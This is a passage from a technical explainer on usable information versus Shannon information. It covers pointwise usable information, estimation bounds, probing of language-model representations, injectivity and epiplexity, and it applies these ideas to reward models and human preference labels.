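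Experiments with neural networks showed a similar pattern. Turgeman and Tirer added noise to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and trained classifiers either on the noisy images or on versions cleaned up by a denoising network. Denoising reduced the error, and the relative benefit first grew with the number of labelled images and then shrank. The denoiser had learned from 15,000 clean, unlabelled images, so some of the benefit could have come from that extra data, but a denoiser trained without clean images gave similar results. A reward model trained on few comparisons might also benefit from processing, although these experiments tested only image classifiers.

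### When usable information exceeds Shannon information

Usable information can be larger than Shannon information. *Data Checklist* says that it is smaller for the bounded model families used in practice. This is true in many common cases, but only if the reader can match the overall distribution of the labels without the signal.

The condition matters because a limited reader can fall short twice, once with the signal and once without it. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) defines the *V-entropy gap*, G, as the amount by which the reader's best loss exceeds the true entropy. The gap is never negative. Substituting it into the definition of usable information gives

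I_V(X→Y) = I(X;Y) + G(Y) − G(Y|X)

Usable information falls when the reader predicts poorly with the signal, and rises when the reader predicts poorly without it, because the signal then looks more helpful than it is. If the reader can match the label distribution, G(Y) is zero and usable information is a lower bound on Shannon information, so a signal with 0.3 bits of usable information must contain at least 0.3 bits of Shannon information.

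Yes/no classifiers normally meet this condition because they can learn how common each label is. Bradley–Terry reward models also meet it if the two answers appear in random order, because each position then wins half the time, which is the probability the model gives when both answers have equal scores.

Optional ignorance alone does not guarantee that the reader can match the label distribution. The earlier reader, who can express only 1%, 50% or 99% confidence, cannot match a distribution in which 90% of labels are "yes". If X reveals the label, the Shannon information is the label's whole entropy, 0.469 bits. Without X, the reader's best option is to predict "yes" with 99% confidence every time, for an average loss of 0.677 bits. With X, the loss falls to 0.014 bits. The usable information is therefore 0.663 bits, more than the label contains.

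Numerical ratings can produce a much larger excess. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers get 1 on a five-point scale and half get 5, and X reveals which. Measured from the midpoint of 3, Y = X = ±2. The Shannon information is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Now take the Gaussian reader with variance 1/2. Without X, its best guess is the midpoint, which gives a squared error of 4. With X the squared error is 0, so the usable information is 4 nats, nearly six times the Shannon information. (Strictly, a Gaussian predicts a density rather than probabilities for separate values. Adding a little random noise to Y, so that it has a density too, leaves the usable information at 4 nats and cannot raise the Shannon information.)

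The excess arises because a single narrow bell curve is a very poor fit for ratings that are all either 1 or 5. Without the signal, the reader's best guess is a rating somewhere between 1 and 5, which nobody gave.

Training a model to predict ratings by minimising squared error amounts to using this Gaussian reader. The usable information is then a reduction in squared error, so it depends on the rating scale. If the developer converts the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100, each rating is 50 points from the midpoint and the usable information becomes 2,500 nats. The Shannon information is still 0.69 nats, because the answers and the judgements are the same. A developer who compared the usable information on either scale with a limit from Fano's inequality, or with the bits in a set of yes/no labels, would greatly overestimate how much information the ratings contain. Developers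 can still use the figures to rank different signals as long as the ratings, the scale and V stay the same, because a higher value then means that a signal explains more of the variance.

If the reader can choose its variance as well as its mean, usable information no longer depends on the scale of the ratings, but it can still exceed Shannon information. Suppose the ratings of ±2 also have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The usable information is then about 3 nats, while the Shannon information is still at most 0.69. The excess arises because, by Xu and colleagues' results, H_V(Y) for this reader is the highest entropy that any variable with the same mean and variance could have, and ratings clustered at two extremes have much less.

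McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a model's log loss can only overestimate an entropy. Estimating Shannon information by subtracting one such overestimate from another therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on it.

One remedy is to have the model predict a probability for each point on the rating scale instead of a single number. If the model can also learn how common each rating is, its usable information cannot exceed the Shannon information. Another remedy is to derive both losses from the same model, using the average of its predictions across all values of X as the prediction without the signal. *ML-PWS* (2025) proves that the difference between the losses is then a lower bound on Shannon information, although it can be negative if the model is poor. For the ratings of ±2, the average has two peaks,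 one at each rating, and the difference is 0.69 nats.

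## How is usable information measured, for a dataset and for one example?

The definition of usable information refers to the best rule in V and the true distribution of signals and labels, neither of which a developer has. A developer can instead train a model, which searches V for a good rule, and test it on held-out examples. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) turned this into a procedure that takes two training runs and also scores each example separately.

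### Two models and a subtraction

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one copy of a model to predict the label from the input.
2. Train a second copy on the same labels, with an empty string in place of every input. This copy can learn only how common each label is.
3. Run both copies on held-out examples and record their log loss on each label.
4. Subtract the first copy's loss from the second copy's loss.

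The average difference estimates the usable information, I_V(X→Y). The difference on a single example is its *pointwise usable information*, or PVI:

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the copy that sees inputs and g is the copy that does not.

If the two values of a yes/no label are equally common, g gives each a probability of 0.5. If g′ gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is log₂(0.9/0.5), or +0.848 bits. If g′ gives it 0.1, the PVI is −2.322 bits. A model that always gives one answer a probability of 0.9, and whose favored answer matches the recorded label nine times in ten, averages 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits, the figure from the medical comparison. PVI on such a label cannot exceed 1 bit but has no lower limit, so a few confident mistakes can cancel the gains from many correct predictions.

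A negative PVI means that the model gave the recorded label a probability below its base rate, though the model may still have predicted the label correctly. If 90% of labels are "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for an example labeled "yes", the PVI is −0.58 bits even though the model still predicts "yes".

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions began to go wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits in all three of their main datasets. That threshold does not apply to preference comparisons, because when a yes/no label is evenly balanced, a prediction is right exactly when its PVI is above zero. With three equally common labels, as in two of their datasets, the change from wrong to right predictions must occur between 0 and 0.58 bits.

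Averaging PVI over part of a dataset, such as one topic or one labeller's comparisons, shows where labels are hard for the model to predict. This average differs from the usable information of that part taken alone. If every example in the part has the same label, a model trained only on that part would predict the label without any input, so the usable information would be zero, but the mean PVI under a model trained on the whole dataset can be above 1 bit. An example's PVI also depends on the rest of the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect "That was great!" to have a different PVI among restaurant reviews than among film reviews.

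### What the first measurements found

The 2022 experiments used BERT and a few other language models, all very small by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. In one dataset, SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In another, CoLA, the task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical.

Some of the lowest-scoring examples had wrong labels. One SNLI pair described a woman laughing and then stated that the woman was not laughing, but it was labelled "follows". It scored −7.9 bits, so BERT gave that label a probability about 1/240 of its base rate. But the ten lowest scores also included a correctly labelled pair about women enjoying table tennis and women playing ping pong. Its label was also "follows", and it scored −8.7 bits. Low PVI picks out labels to which the model assigned low probability,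 and a person has to check whether the label or the model is wrong. This method works only on held-out examples, since a model can memorise a wrong label from its training data and give it a high PVI.

PVI scores for SNLI examples had correlations above 0.80 between different models, so largely the same examples were hard for each model. On CoLA, which held less usable information for these models, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. Four training runs of BERT on SNLI with different random seeds gave correlations above 0.85. A single PVI score is therefore more trustworthy when the dataset has plenty of usable information, since chance differences between models then make up less of the score.

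Usable information was also more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy was. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the tenth pass, each model's estimated usable information was at its lowest, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The estimate is based on log loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the right label, and that probability can fall a long way before the prediction changes. Overconfidence can also lower the estimate without changing accuracy. On a balanced yes/no label, a model that is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99.9% probability to its prediction has an average loss of 0.998 bits. Its estimated usable information is therefore 0.002 bits, compared with 0.531 bits if it assigned 90% probability.

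### Prompting instead of training

Training two copies of a large language model takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the training with two prompts to the same model. One prompt contains a few worked examples, each an input with its label, followed by the new input. The other contains the same labels with the inputs left blank. In-context PVI is the difference between the recorded label's log probabilities under the two prompts.

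The scores depend on which worked examples go into the prompt. The correlation between scores from different sets of examples averaged 0.55, with a median of 0.71, and was below 0.3 in 23% of cases. Lu and colleagues call the estimates stable, partly because they found no significant difference between the sets' average scores. But that test compares only averages, so it does not show that individual examples keep their scores.

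The results also varied with model size. Human labellers tend to agree more on examples with higher ordinary PVI, with a correlation of about 0.3, but for most models below seven billion parameters, in-context PVI correlated negatively with human agreement. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the original method for small models that are easy to train, and they acknowledge that in-context PVI still lacks a theoretical analysis. One gap is that prompting does not search V for its best rule, so the score describes a particular model with a particular prompt. That may be what a developer wants to know about a prompted judge, but it is not I_V as defined.

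### How large the error can be

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error. It applies to a slightly different estimate, in which the same N examples serve both to find the best rule and to measure its loss. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|estimate − I_V(X→Y)| ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R is the *Rademacher complexity* of V, which measures how well its rules can fit random noise on N examples. Every rule in V must give log probabilities between −B and B. A smaller δ gives more confidence and a wider margin. The result is in nats.

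Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.025) and uses models whose predicted probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, so B is 4.6. The second term is 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits, which is large for a label that carries at most 1 bit. Reducing the term to a tenth of that size requires 100 times as many comparisons.

The first term depends on the family. For simple families, R also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Xu and colleagues work out the case of linear prediction with a Gaussian, where the limit depends on the maximum length of the input and output vectors and not directly on their number of dimensions. But for a network flexible enough to fit any labels on the 10,000 comparisons, R is about B/2, so the first term alone is 9.2 nats and the limit is useless.

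Held-out testing gives a much narrower margin of error but supports a weaker claim. Once the two copies are trained, the average PVI on held-out data is an ordinary sample mean. In the 90/10 example, individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.95 bits, so 10,000 held-out comparisons give the average to within about 0.02 bits. This margin covers only sampling error in the test set. V may also contain a better rule that training missed, which would lower the loss with the input and so raise the estimate. If the base rates are known, as they are when a developer presents two answers in random order, the held-out average is therefore a lower bound on usable information, apart from sampling error.

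More training data may also raise the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by training BERT on growing fractions of SNLI, and found that 80% of the data gave the same estimate, on average, as all of it. A plateau like this suggests, but cannot prove, that more data would not raise the estimate further.

### Why Shannon information is harder to estimate

McAllester and Stratos prove that no method can guarantee a large value of Shannon information from a modest sample. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence whatever the distribution. With at least 96% probability, the number it returns is no more than

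2 ln N + 5 nats

The reason is easiest to see for entropy, which mutual information cannot exceed. If N draws from a variable are all different, the variable might have infinitely many values, or only about N² equally likely ones, since N draws from that many values often contain no repeats. In the second case the entropy is only about 2 ln N nats, so a lower bound that has to hold in both cases cannot be much higher than that.

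With 10,000 samples the limit is about 34 bits. This matters when measuring the information shared by two long texts, or by a text and a model's internal representation, because that can be hundreds of bits. It does not affect a yes/no label, which carries at most 1 bit.

With yes/no labels, it can also be hard to tell how much information the texts carry about the labels. Suppose that no two comparisons in a dataset use the same texts and that the labels look like coin flips. If they are coin flips, the texts carry 0 bits about each label. If a rule as erratic as a random lookup table fixes every label, the texts carry 1 bit about each label, but the dataset looks the same. Successful prediction on held-out examples can show that the texts carry information, but failed prediction cannot show that they carry none unless the developer assumes something about the rule. A second label on each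 comparison would help, because labels that follow a fixed rule would always agree.

Estimators of mutual information designed for high-dimensional data have their own weaknesses. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), a popular method, trains a model to pick the true partner of x out of a batch. Picking correctly from 128 candidates provides at most log₂ 128 = 7 bits, so the estimate cannot exceed 7 bits even if the true value is 100 bits. Xu and colleagues point out that another method, NWJ, has no such cap, but its variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

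Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared three kinds of estimator on problems whose true mutual information they knew, such as images paired by class or by brightness. They concluded that there is "no universal winner". Methods based on distances between neighbouring points were accurate and needed little computation when the data had few dimensions, but were impractical on raw images. Variational methods, which train a network to tell real pairs from random ones, worked with as few as 500 samples when the true value was low, but failed when it was high. Generative methods, which model the data's distribution, could estimate high values but needed many samples and tended to overestimate without them.

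One benchmark test bears directly on the difference between Shannon and usable information. Foresti and colleagues applied invertible transformations to the data, which leave Shannon information unchanged. All the estimators did considerably worse on the transformed data, although a perfect estimator of Shannon information would have produced the same estimate before and after.

### Variational estimates measure usable information

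The reason is clearest for an estimator that uses a *decoder*, a model q that predicts y from x. Subtracting its average log loss from the entropy of Y gives a lower bound on Shannon information, because no decoder's loss can fall below H(Y|X), and training q raises this bound. But training can choose only among the decoders that the network's design allows. If V is that set, the best achievable value is

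H(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

which equals I_V(X→Y) whenever V can match the overall frequencies of the labels. A researcher who fixes a family of decoders, trains one and reports a "lower bound on mutual information" has in effect estimated usable information for that family. A transformation that makes the signal harder to decode lowers the result, even if it destroys nothing.

McAllester and Stratos estimate Shannon information by subtracting one model's log loss from another's. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the same calculation for usable information, apart from the choice of models. If the goal is Shannon information, any shortfall of the best decoder in V is an error, usually of unknown size. Usable information is defined relative to V, so that shortfall is part of the quantity being measured, and only imperfect training and limited data cause errors. Xu and colleagues see their measure's explicit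 assumptions as an advantage.

Some variational methods replace the decoder with a *critic*, which scores pairs of x and y. Their results depend on the family of critics in the same way, but the value they approach need not equal I_V.

### What a signal adds to a known feature

A developer often wants to know what a signal adds to something simpler. For example, a reward model's representation may predict human preferences well only because it records which answer is longer. *Conditional probing* shows that subtracting the usable information in length alone from the usable information in the representation can give the wrong answer when the two carry different information.

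Suppose that in three-quarters of comparisons one answer is longer, and labellers always choose it. In the rest, the answers have equal length and labellers choose the more accurate one. A representation R records accuracy only for the pairs of equal length. A logistic model can get 0.75 bits from length alone and 0.25 bits from R alone. Subtracting the value for length from the value for R gives −0.5 bits, as if R made prediction worse. But a logistic model given both gets the full 1 bit, so R adds 0.25 bits to length.

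*Conditional usable information* measures this addition. For a baseline B and a signal X,

I_V(X→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

To estimate how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline, a researcher trains one probe on the baseline followed by the representation, and another on the baseline followed by zeros. The zeros keep the two inputs the same size. When the baseline and the added information are both text, the researcher can join them into one input.

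A signal's conditional value can also exceed the information it provides by itself. In the earlier example, where labellers preferred the longer answer only for complex questions, complexity alone carried no information about the preferred answer. A reader that already has the length comparison, and can multiply the two features, gains a full bit from complexity.

*Conditional probing* applied the measure to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word embeddings. With simple subtraction, the first layer scored 0.20 bits on parts of speech and the second scored 0.16. Conditioning on the word embeddings halved the gap, with scores of 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from losing information that the embeddings already supplied.

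Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much usable information BERT could extract from posts labelled as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. The full text gave 0.724 bits about the label, and a list of just 50 potentially offensive words gave 0.490 bits. To test whether those words helped only by revealing that a post was negative, the researchers conditioned on sentiment. The words still added 0.482 bits, so sentiment explained almost none of their value. The sentiment labels came from an automatic classifier with three categories, and a finer measure might have explained more.

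### Floors and ceilings

A figure such as 0.3 bits is hard to judge without knowing how much was available. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a declared set of simple inputs already achieves. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a probe's normalised score is its share of that gap:

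(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg uses R² for numerical targets and accuracy for categories, not bits, but the same construction would work with usable information.

In one experiment, small transformers learned to pool the results of simulated studies. When Garg made the studies noisier, the data became less informative, but the models still captured about the same share of the information that remained. A probe's R² on one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore covered 78% of the range between baseline and ceiling before the change and 82% after. The drop in R² alone could suggest that the representation had deteriorated, and so could conditional probing, because the gain over the baseline roughly halved.

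Garg also reanalysed published probes of language models. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal states, with accuracies of 0.94–0.98. A simple classifier given only the conversation text reached 0.92–0.98, so those scores do not show that the model had inferred anything about its users. The evidence was stronger for probes that predict whether a statement is true. After training on statements about the sizes of numbers, these probes were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier based on surface wording performed at chance.

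The quality of a floor depends on the simple inputs used to set it, so Garg recommends declaring them before looking at any probe scores. Ceilings are harder to estimate. Garg could not estimate one for most of the published probes and set it to 1, which can only understate the share recovered. An estimated ceiling that is too low overstates the share. This can easily happen if the developer estimates the ceiling by running the same restricted reader on the raw input. A model's processing can make information more usable than it was in the raw input, so the ceiling has to come from the strongest available reader.

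For human labels, repeated judgements give an upper limit on the information that the texts carry about a label, without reference to any reader. Suppose that labellers are interchangeable, judge independently and agree on a comparison with average probability a. The entropy of a yes/no label that is "yes" with probability p is at least 4p(1 − p) bits, so at least 2(1 − a) bits of uncertainty about one person's label remain after reading the texts. The experts who compared research reports in the study described earlier agreed 71.4% of the time. On these assumptions, at least 0.572 bits remain, so the texts carry at most 0.428 bits about one expert's choice. A reward model that extracted 0.4 bits would be close to this limit, although its score might look poor next to a maximum of 1 bit.

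### When the reading is near zero

A near-zero estimate means that this family, with this training, found almost no information. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a channel copies one of 256 equally likely symbols without error and so carries 8 bits. A critic that assigns every pair the same score gives an estimate of exactly zero. Zero is a valid lower bound on the 8 bits, but it puts no upper limit on what the channel carries. Politis and Pappas treat such estimates as failures to detect information, not as evidence that there is little to detect.

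A low estimate of usable information can have several causes. The model family may not contain the right rule, as when a logistic model is used to predict a preference that depends on the product of two features. More data won't help in that case, and a different family is needed. Training may have used too few examples or stopped at a poor solution, which a larger training set or another run can reveal. Or the model may predict well but with far too much confidence, like the one that was right 90% of the time but scored 0.002 bits. Comparing the model's accuracy with the base rate reveals this problem, and recalibrating its probabilities on separate data recovers most of the missing information.

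A null result is more convincing when the same set-up has detected usable information in other inputs. In SNLI, BERT's average PVI was between −0.02 and 0.03 bits, depending on the label, when the input was only the first sentence of each pair. It was more than 0.55 bits for every label with only the second sentence, and more than 1 bit with both. BERT could clearly learn from this kind of text with this much data, so the first sentence alone probably contains little information that a model like BERT can use. A developer without such a comparison can create one by adding a known signal to the input and checking that the estimate rises.

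## Which reader should the measure assume?

The obvious choice is the strongest reader available, because a weak reader can miss information that is there. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued for this choice in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Researchers at the time were training probes to predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a language model's internal states. Many preferred simple probes, because a complex one might learn the grammar on its own and reveal little about the states.

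Pimentel and colleagues saw no difference between a probe learning the task and a probe finding what the states contain. They treated probing as a way to estimate the Shannon information between a representation R and a target T. Any probe's loss gives a lower bound on I(T;R), as described earlier for decoders. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, so on this view restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

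### An injective map keeps everything

The same paper contains a result that makes the estimate nearly pointless. An *injective* map never sends two different inputs to the same output. Let X be the text that a model reads, and let R = φ(X) be its representation, with φ injective. The model computes R from X, so the data processing inequality gives

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;X)

Each R also comes from only one text, so a reader with unlimited computation can look up that text. This makes X a function of R, and the inequality applies in the other direction:

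I(T;X) ≤ I(T;R)

The two quantities are therefore equal. The derivation holds for any target T, however the model was trained, so the representation carries exactly as much information about every target as the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed injectivity, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later proved it for standard decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. The proof covers the model's state at the last token, which is also what a reward model normally scores. For any two different prompts, the distance between their states is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. At least one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different states, so the function is not zero everywhere, and randomly chosen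 weights separate the prompts with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that any finite number of ordinary training steps preserves this property, and they found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models. Coarse rounding of the model's numbers or identical embeddings for two words can break the guarantee.

In Shannon's sense, a reward model's representation therefore almost always retains everything that the question and answers reveal about the intended target. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights and of a reward model trained on reversed labels.

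The argument even applies to the score. If two texts have different representations R₁ and R₂, a linear head with weights w gives them the same score only if w · (R₁ − R₂) = 0, which almost no choice of weights satisfies. In exact arithmetic, each text in a finite collection therefore gets a different score, and the score alone carries as much Shannon information as the full text.

For example, let L be +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one, and let A be +1 for an accurate answer and −1 for an inaccurate one. Suppose the four combinations are equally common and the reward model's score is 2L + 0.001A. Long answers score 2.001 if accurate and 1.999 if not, and short answers score −1.999 if accurate and −2.001 if not. The score reveals A exactly, so it carries a full bit about accuracy. But a policy gains 4 points by making an answer long rather than short, and only 0.002 by making it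 accurate rather than inaccurate. Rounding can also remove the information about accuracy, since bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, stores both 2.001 and 1.999 as 2.

Looking up the text can also be hard. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly by trying each possible next token until one reproduces the observed state. The algorithm needs the states at every position, and they left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly says that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, but computing that answer is the hard part.

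Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how much this difficulty matters. They tested eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, BERT's representations reduced uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, while fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. In Turkish, fastText reduced uncertainty more, to 0.23 bits compared with 0.36 for BERT. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages.

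If BERT is injective, it cannot carry less Shannon information than fastText, because a reader could recover the word from BERT's representation and look up its fastText vector. The probes had failed to learn this lookup from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT might make information easier to extract, and they called for a rigorous definition of ease. They doubted that the number of layers in a probe could measure ease, since a network with one wide enough hidden layer can represent practically any function.

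### Limiting the rules

*Conditional probing* responds that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information. Its example is a representation that assigns each sentence a unique, arbitrary integer. This representation has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's, but BERT's is far more useful, and the two differ greatly in usable information for a linear reader. The choice of predictive family V is then a hypothesis about how the representation encodes a property. A linear V, for instance, tests whether the property lies along a direction in the model's internal space.

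This reply makes the question meaningful again but does not settle which family V to use. *Conditional probing* deliberately does not say which family is correct and recommends choosing one for reasons outside the theory. The choice can reverse a conclusion. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* shows that two representations may differ for a restricted reader and be equivalent for a more expressive one.

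### Limiting the labels

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, proposed limiting the reader's data. Their reader starts with a *prior*, a set of initial beliefs, and updates it on a set d of N labelled examples. It then predicts the target with probabilities p(t|d) if it does not see the representation and p(t|r,d) if it does. The *Bayesian mutual information* is the difference in average log loss:

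I_θ(R→T | d) = E[−log p(t|d)] − E[−log p(t|r,d)]

The subscript θ marks the reader's beliefs, but E averages over the true distribution, so unjustified confidence lowers the result. Suppose two answers are equally likely to win whatever their length, and a reader that has seen no labels expects the longer one to win two times in three. Without the lengths, the reader's log loss is 1 bit per comparison. When it knows the lengths, its loss is 0.585 bits half the time and 1.585 bits the other half, an average of 1.085. The Shannon information is zero, but the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits, even though the reader believes its uncertainty has fallen to 0.918 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell use a general version of this example.

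In the experiments, the reader's initial predictions ignored R, so the measure started at zero. As N grows, under standard technical conditions, the measure approaches Shannon information if the true distribution is among those the reader considers possible, and otherwise approaches usable information for the reader's family of rules. At intermediate N it can be negative, although neither limit can be.

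Pimentel and Cotterell measured how the extractable information changes with the amount of data by training probes on anything from one example to a full dataset, in four languages. With few examples, the measured information about the grammatical relation between English words was negative for BERT and two related models, but stayed positive for fastText. They also gave each English word a fixed list of random numbers. Part-of-speech information was much harder to extract from these lists than from fastText, but with enough data the amount extracted slowly approached fastText's. This fits the injectivity argument, because both kinds of vector identify the word.

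More input can hurt because the reader has more to estimate from the same labels. When the number of labels, N, is large, each weight in an unpenalised logistic reader adds about 1/(2N) nats to its loss on new examples. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, the total is about 0.03 bits with 100,000 labels and 0.15 bits with 20,000. Unless the representation adds more usable information than that to a simple feature such as length, the reader does better with length alone. A true Bayesian reader with a well-chosen prior would discount unreliable weights. Pimentel and Cotterell approximated their Bayesian reader with a single fitted network, which probably exaggerates the harm from extra input.

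Usable information does not account for this drawback or for the benefit of removing irrelevant dimensions. A developer who can afford 2,000 expert labels should therefore compare representations by how much a reader gains from 2,000 labels, even if another representation would do better with unlimited data.

### Limiting the computing time

*Epiplexity*, introduced by Finzi and colleagues, limits the reader by computing time and measures how much structure it can learn from a dataset D. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit τ. The best program, P*, minimises

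|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The epiplexity S_τ(D) is the length of P*. The second term for P*, called the *time-bounded entropy* H_τ(D), is the part of the data that still looks random to this reader.

A version of epiplexity for labels counts only the length of the program that predicts them from the texts. Suppose a 100-bit program predicts preference labels with an average loss of 0.8 bits, and a 2,000-bit program does so with a loss of 0.5 bits. For 1,000 labels, the totals of program length and loss are 900 and 2,500 bits. The short program has the smaller total, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. For 10,000 labels, the totals are 8,100 and 7,000 bits, so the epiplexity is 2,000 bits. Labels decided by coin flips have almost no epiplexity, however many there are,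 because no program predicts them better than a short one that always answers "50%".

Storing a neural network's weights would overstate the length of its program, so Finzi and colleagues encode the training process instead. Their quick estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. A more rigorous method, which typically takes two to ten times as long, trains a student model on samples from a teacher and counts the bits needed to convey them. When they compared datasets, web text had the most epiplexity and small images had the least, although the images contained the most total information. Over 99% of the images' information was random detail, such as exact pixel values.

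Finzi and colleagues use these quantities to resolve three apparent paradoxes:

1. *Deterministic processing cannot increase information.* For a reader with limited time it can. Of the earlier examples, a pseudorandom generator adds apparent randomness and AlphaZero's self-play adds structure.
2. *Information does not depend on the order of the data.* In the chess experiment described earlier, the version with the final position first also had higher epiplexity. Models trained on that version were better, after further training, at judging which side was ahead.
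3. *A model that matches its data's distribution learns nothing beyond the process that generated the data.* A crime writer can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues.

The test of the third case used sequences of eight symbols, in which a table of probabilities determined each next symbol. A transformer received the table with some probabilities hidden, followed by the sequence. It learned to estimate the hidden probabilities from the sequence, which the program that generated the data never had to do. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

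More computing time usually reveals more structure, but it can also reveal a shorter explanation. For a model that could work through the intermediate steps of the cellular automaton rule 54, epiplexity dropped suddenly above a certain compute budget, probably because the model had learned to apply the simple underlying rule directly.

Finzi and colleagues object that usable information limits the rules a reader may use but not the time it takes to find them. Their own estimates count both training and use against one budget. They also warn that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so high epiplexity does not guarantee relevance to a particular task. In the earlier example, the epiplexity would be the same whether the 2,000-bit program captured labellers' standards of accuracy or an elaborate taste in formatting. Epiplexity can help a developer judge how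 much there is to learn from a dataset, but supporting a claim about the intended target requires a measure that refers to that target.

### The readers in supervision

When people train a model from feedback, the external reason for choosing a reader usually exists, because something in particular will use the signal.

| Reader | What it receives | Rules it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's linear head | The representation R of each answer | A weighted sum |
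| Policy in training | A score for each answer it writes | Whatever its training method can learn from scores |
| Auditor's probe | R, with labels the auditor has collected | Any family the auditor can train |
| Human judge | The text of the answers | Whatever the person can work out in the time available |

"The linear head" can mean the whole family of possible linear heads or the one the developer has already trained. If R stores length and accuracy as separate numbers, a new linear head could recover accuracy perfectly, while the existing head, with weights of 2 on length and 0.001 on accuracy, barely uses it. The right reader is the whole family if the developer plans to retrain the head, and the existing head otherwise.

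Two papers explicitly treat the head as a reader. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) divides a reward model into an encoder, which produces a representation, and a decoder, which predicts the human ranking from it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* analyses *stitching*, in which a trained adapter connects one model's representation to another model's fixed head. Any rise in the head's loss above its loss on its own model's representation is the conditional usable information that the first model's representation does not supply to that head.

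The policy is a more distant reader, since it never receives R. An accuracy bonus of 0.002 helps it little if other features move the score by several points. If a policy's states lack some information, the cause could be the reward or the network. *When Does Reward Teach State?* separates these two causes by also training the same kind of network directly on that information. If direct training succeeds where reward training failed, the network was capable of representing the information.

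An auditor can choose a reader that suits the question, but the choice affects the findings. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examined a reward model trained on 400,000 preference comparisons. It measured how close the model's internal representation of each example was to the centre of each of several predefined preference dimensions. Some examples were far from every centre, and what produced their rewards remained uncertain. The paper plausibly interprets closeness as a sign that the reward relies more on that dimension, but closeness shows only that an auditor can read the dimension from R. The head may still give it little weight.

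Nobody can write down V for a human judge or train the judge until they reach their best rule. The Bayesian measure fits better because it scores the beliefs the judge actually has. Suppose an oversight model's advice is right 80% of the time on balanced yes/no questions. Compared with giving even odds, a person who assigns the advice an 80% probability of being right gains 0.278 bits on average, while one who assigns it 99% loses 0.340 bits. A developer can measure this gain or loss by asking people for probabilities with and without the advice. A language model's performance with the same advice would be a poor substitute, because the model may have different prior beliefs and more time to check.

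### Two readers of the same states

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) compared how well different readers recover human preferences from one model. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin left it unchanged and trained probes on its states to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, using 32,000 comparisons for training and 8,000 for testing.

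A linear probe on the states from the last of the four passes picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network picked it 64.9% of the time. However, the linear probe used all 2,048 numbers in each state, while the network used a 512-number summary. A linear probe given the same summary reached 62.5%, which leaves a gap of 2.3 points after rounding (95% interval 1.5 to 3.1). Kirin averaged the network over five training runs, which may explain part of this gap.

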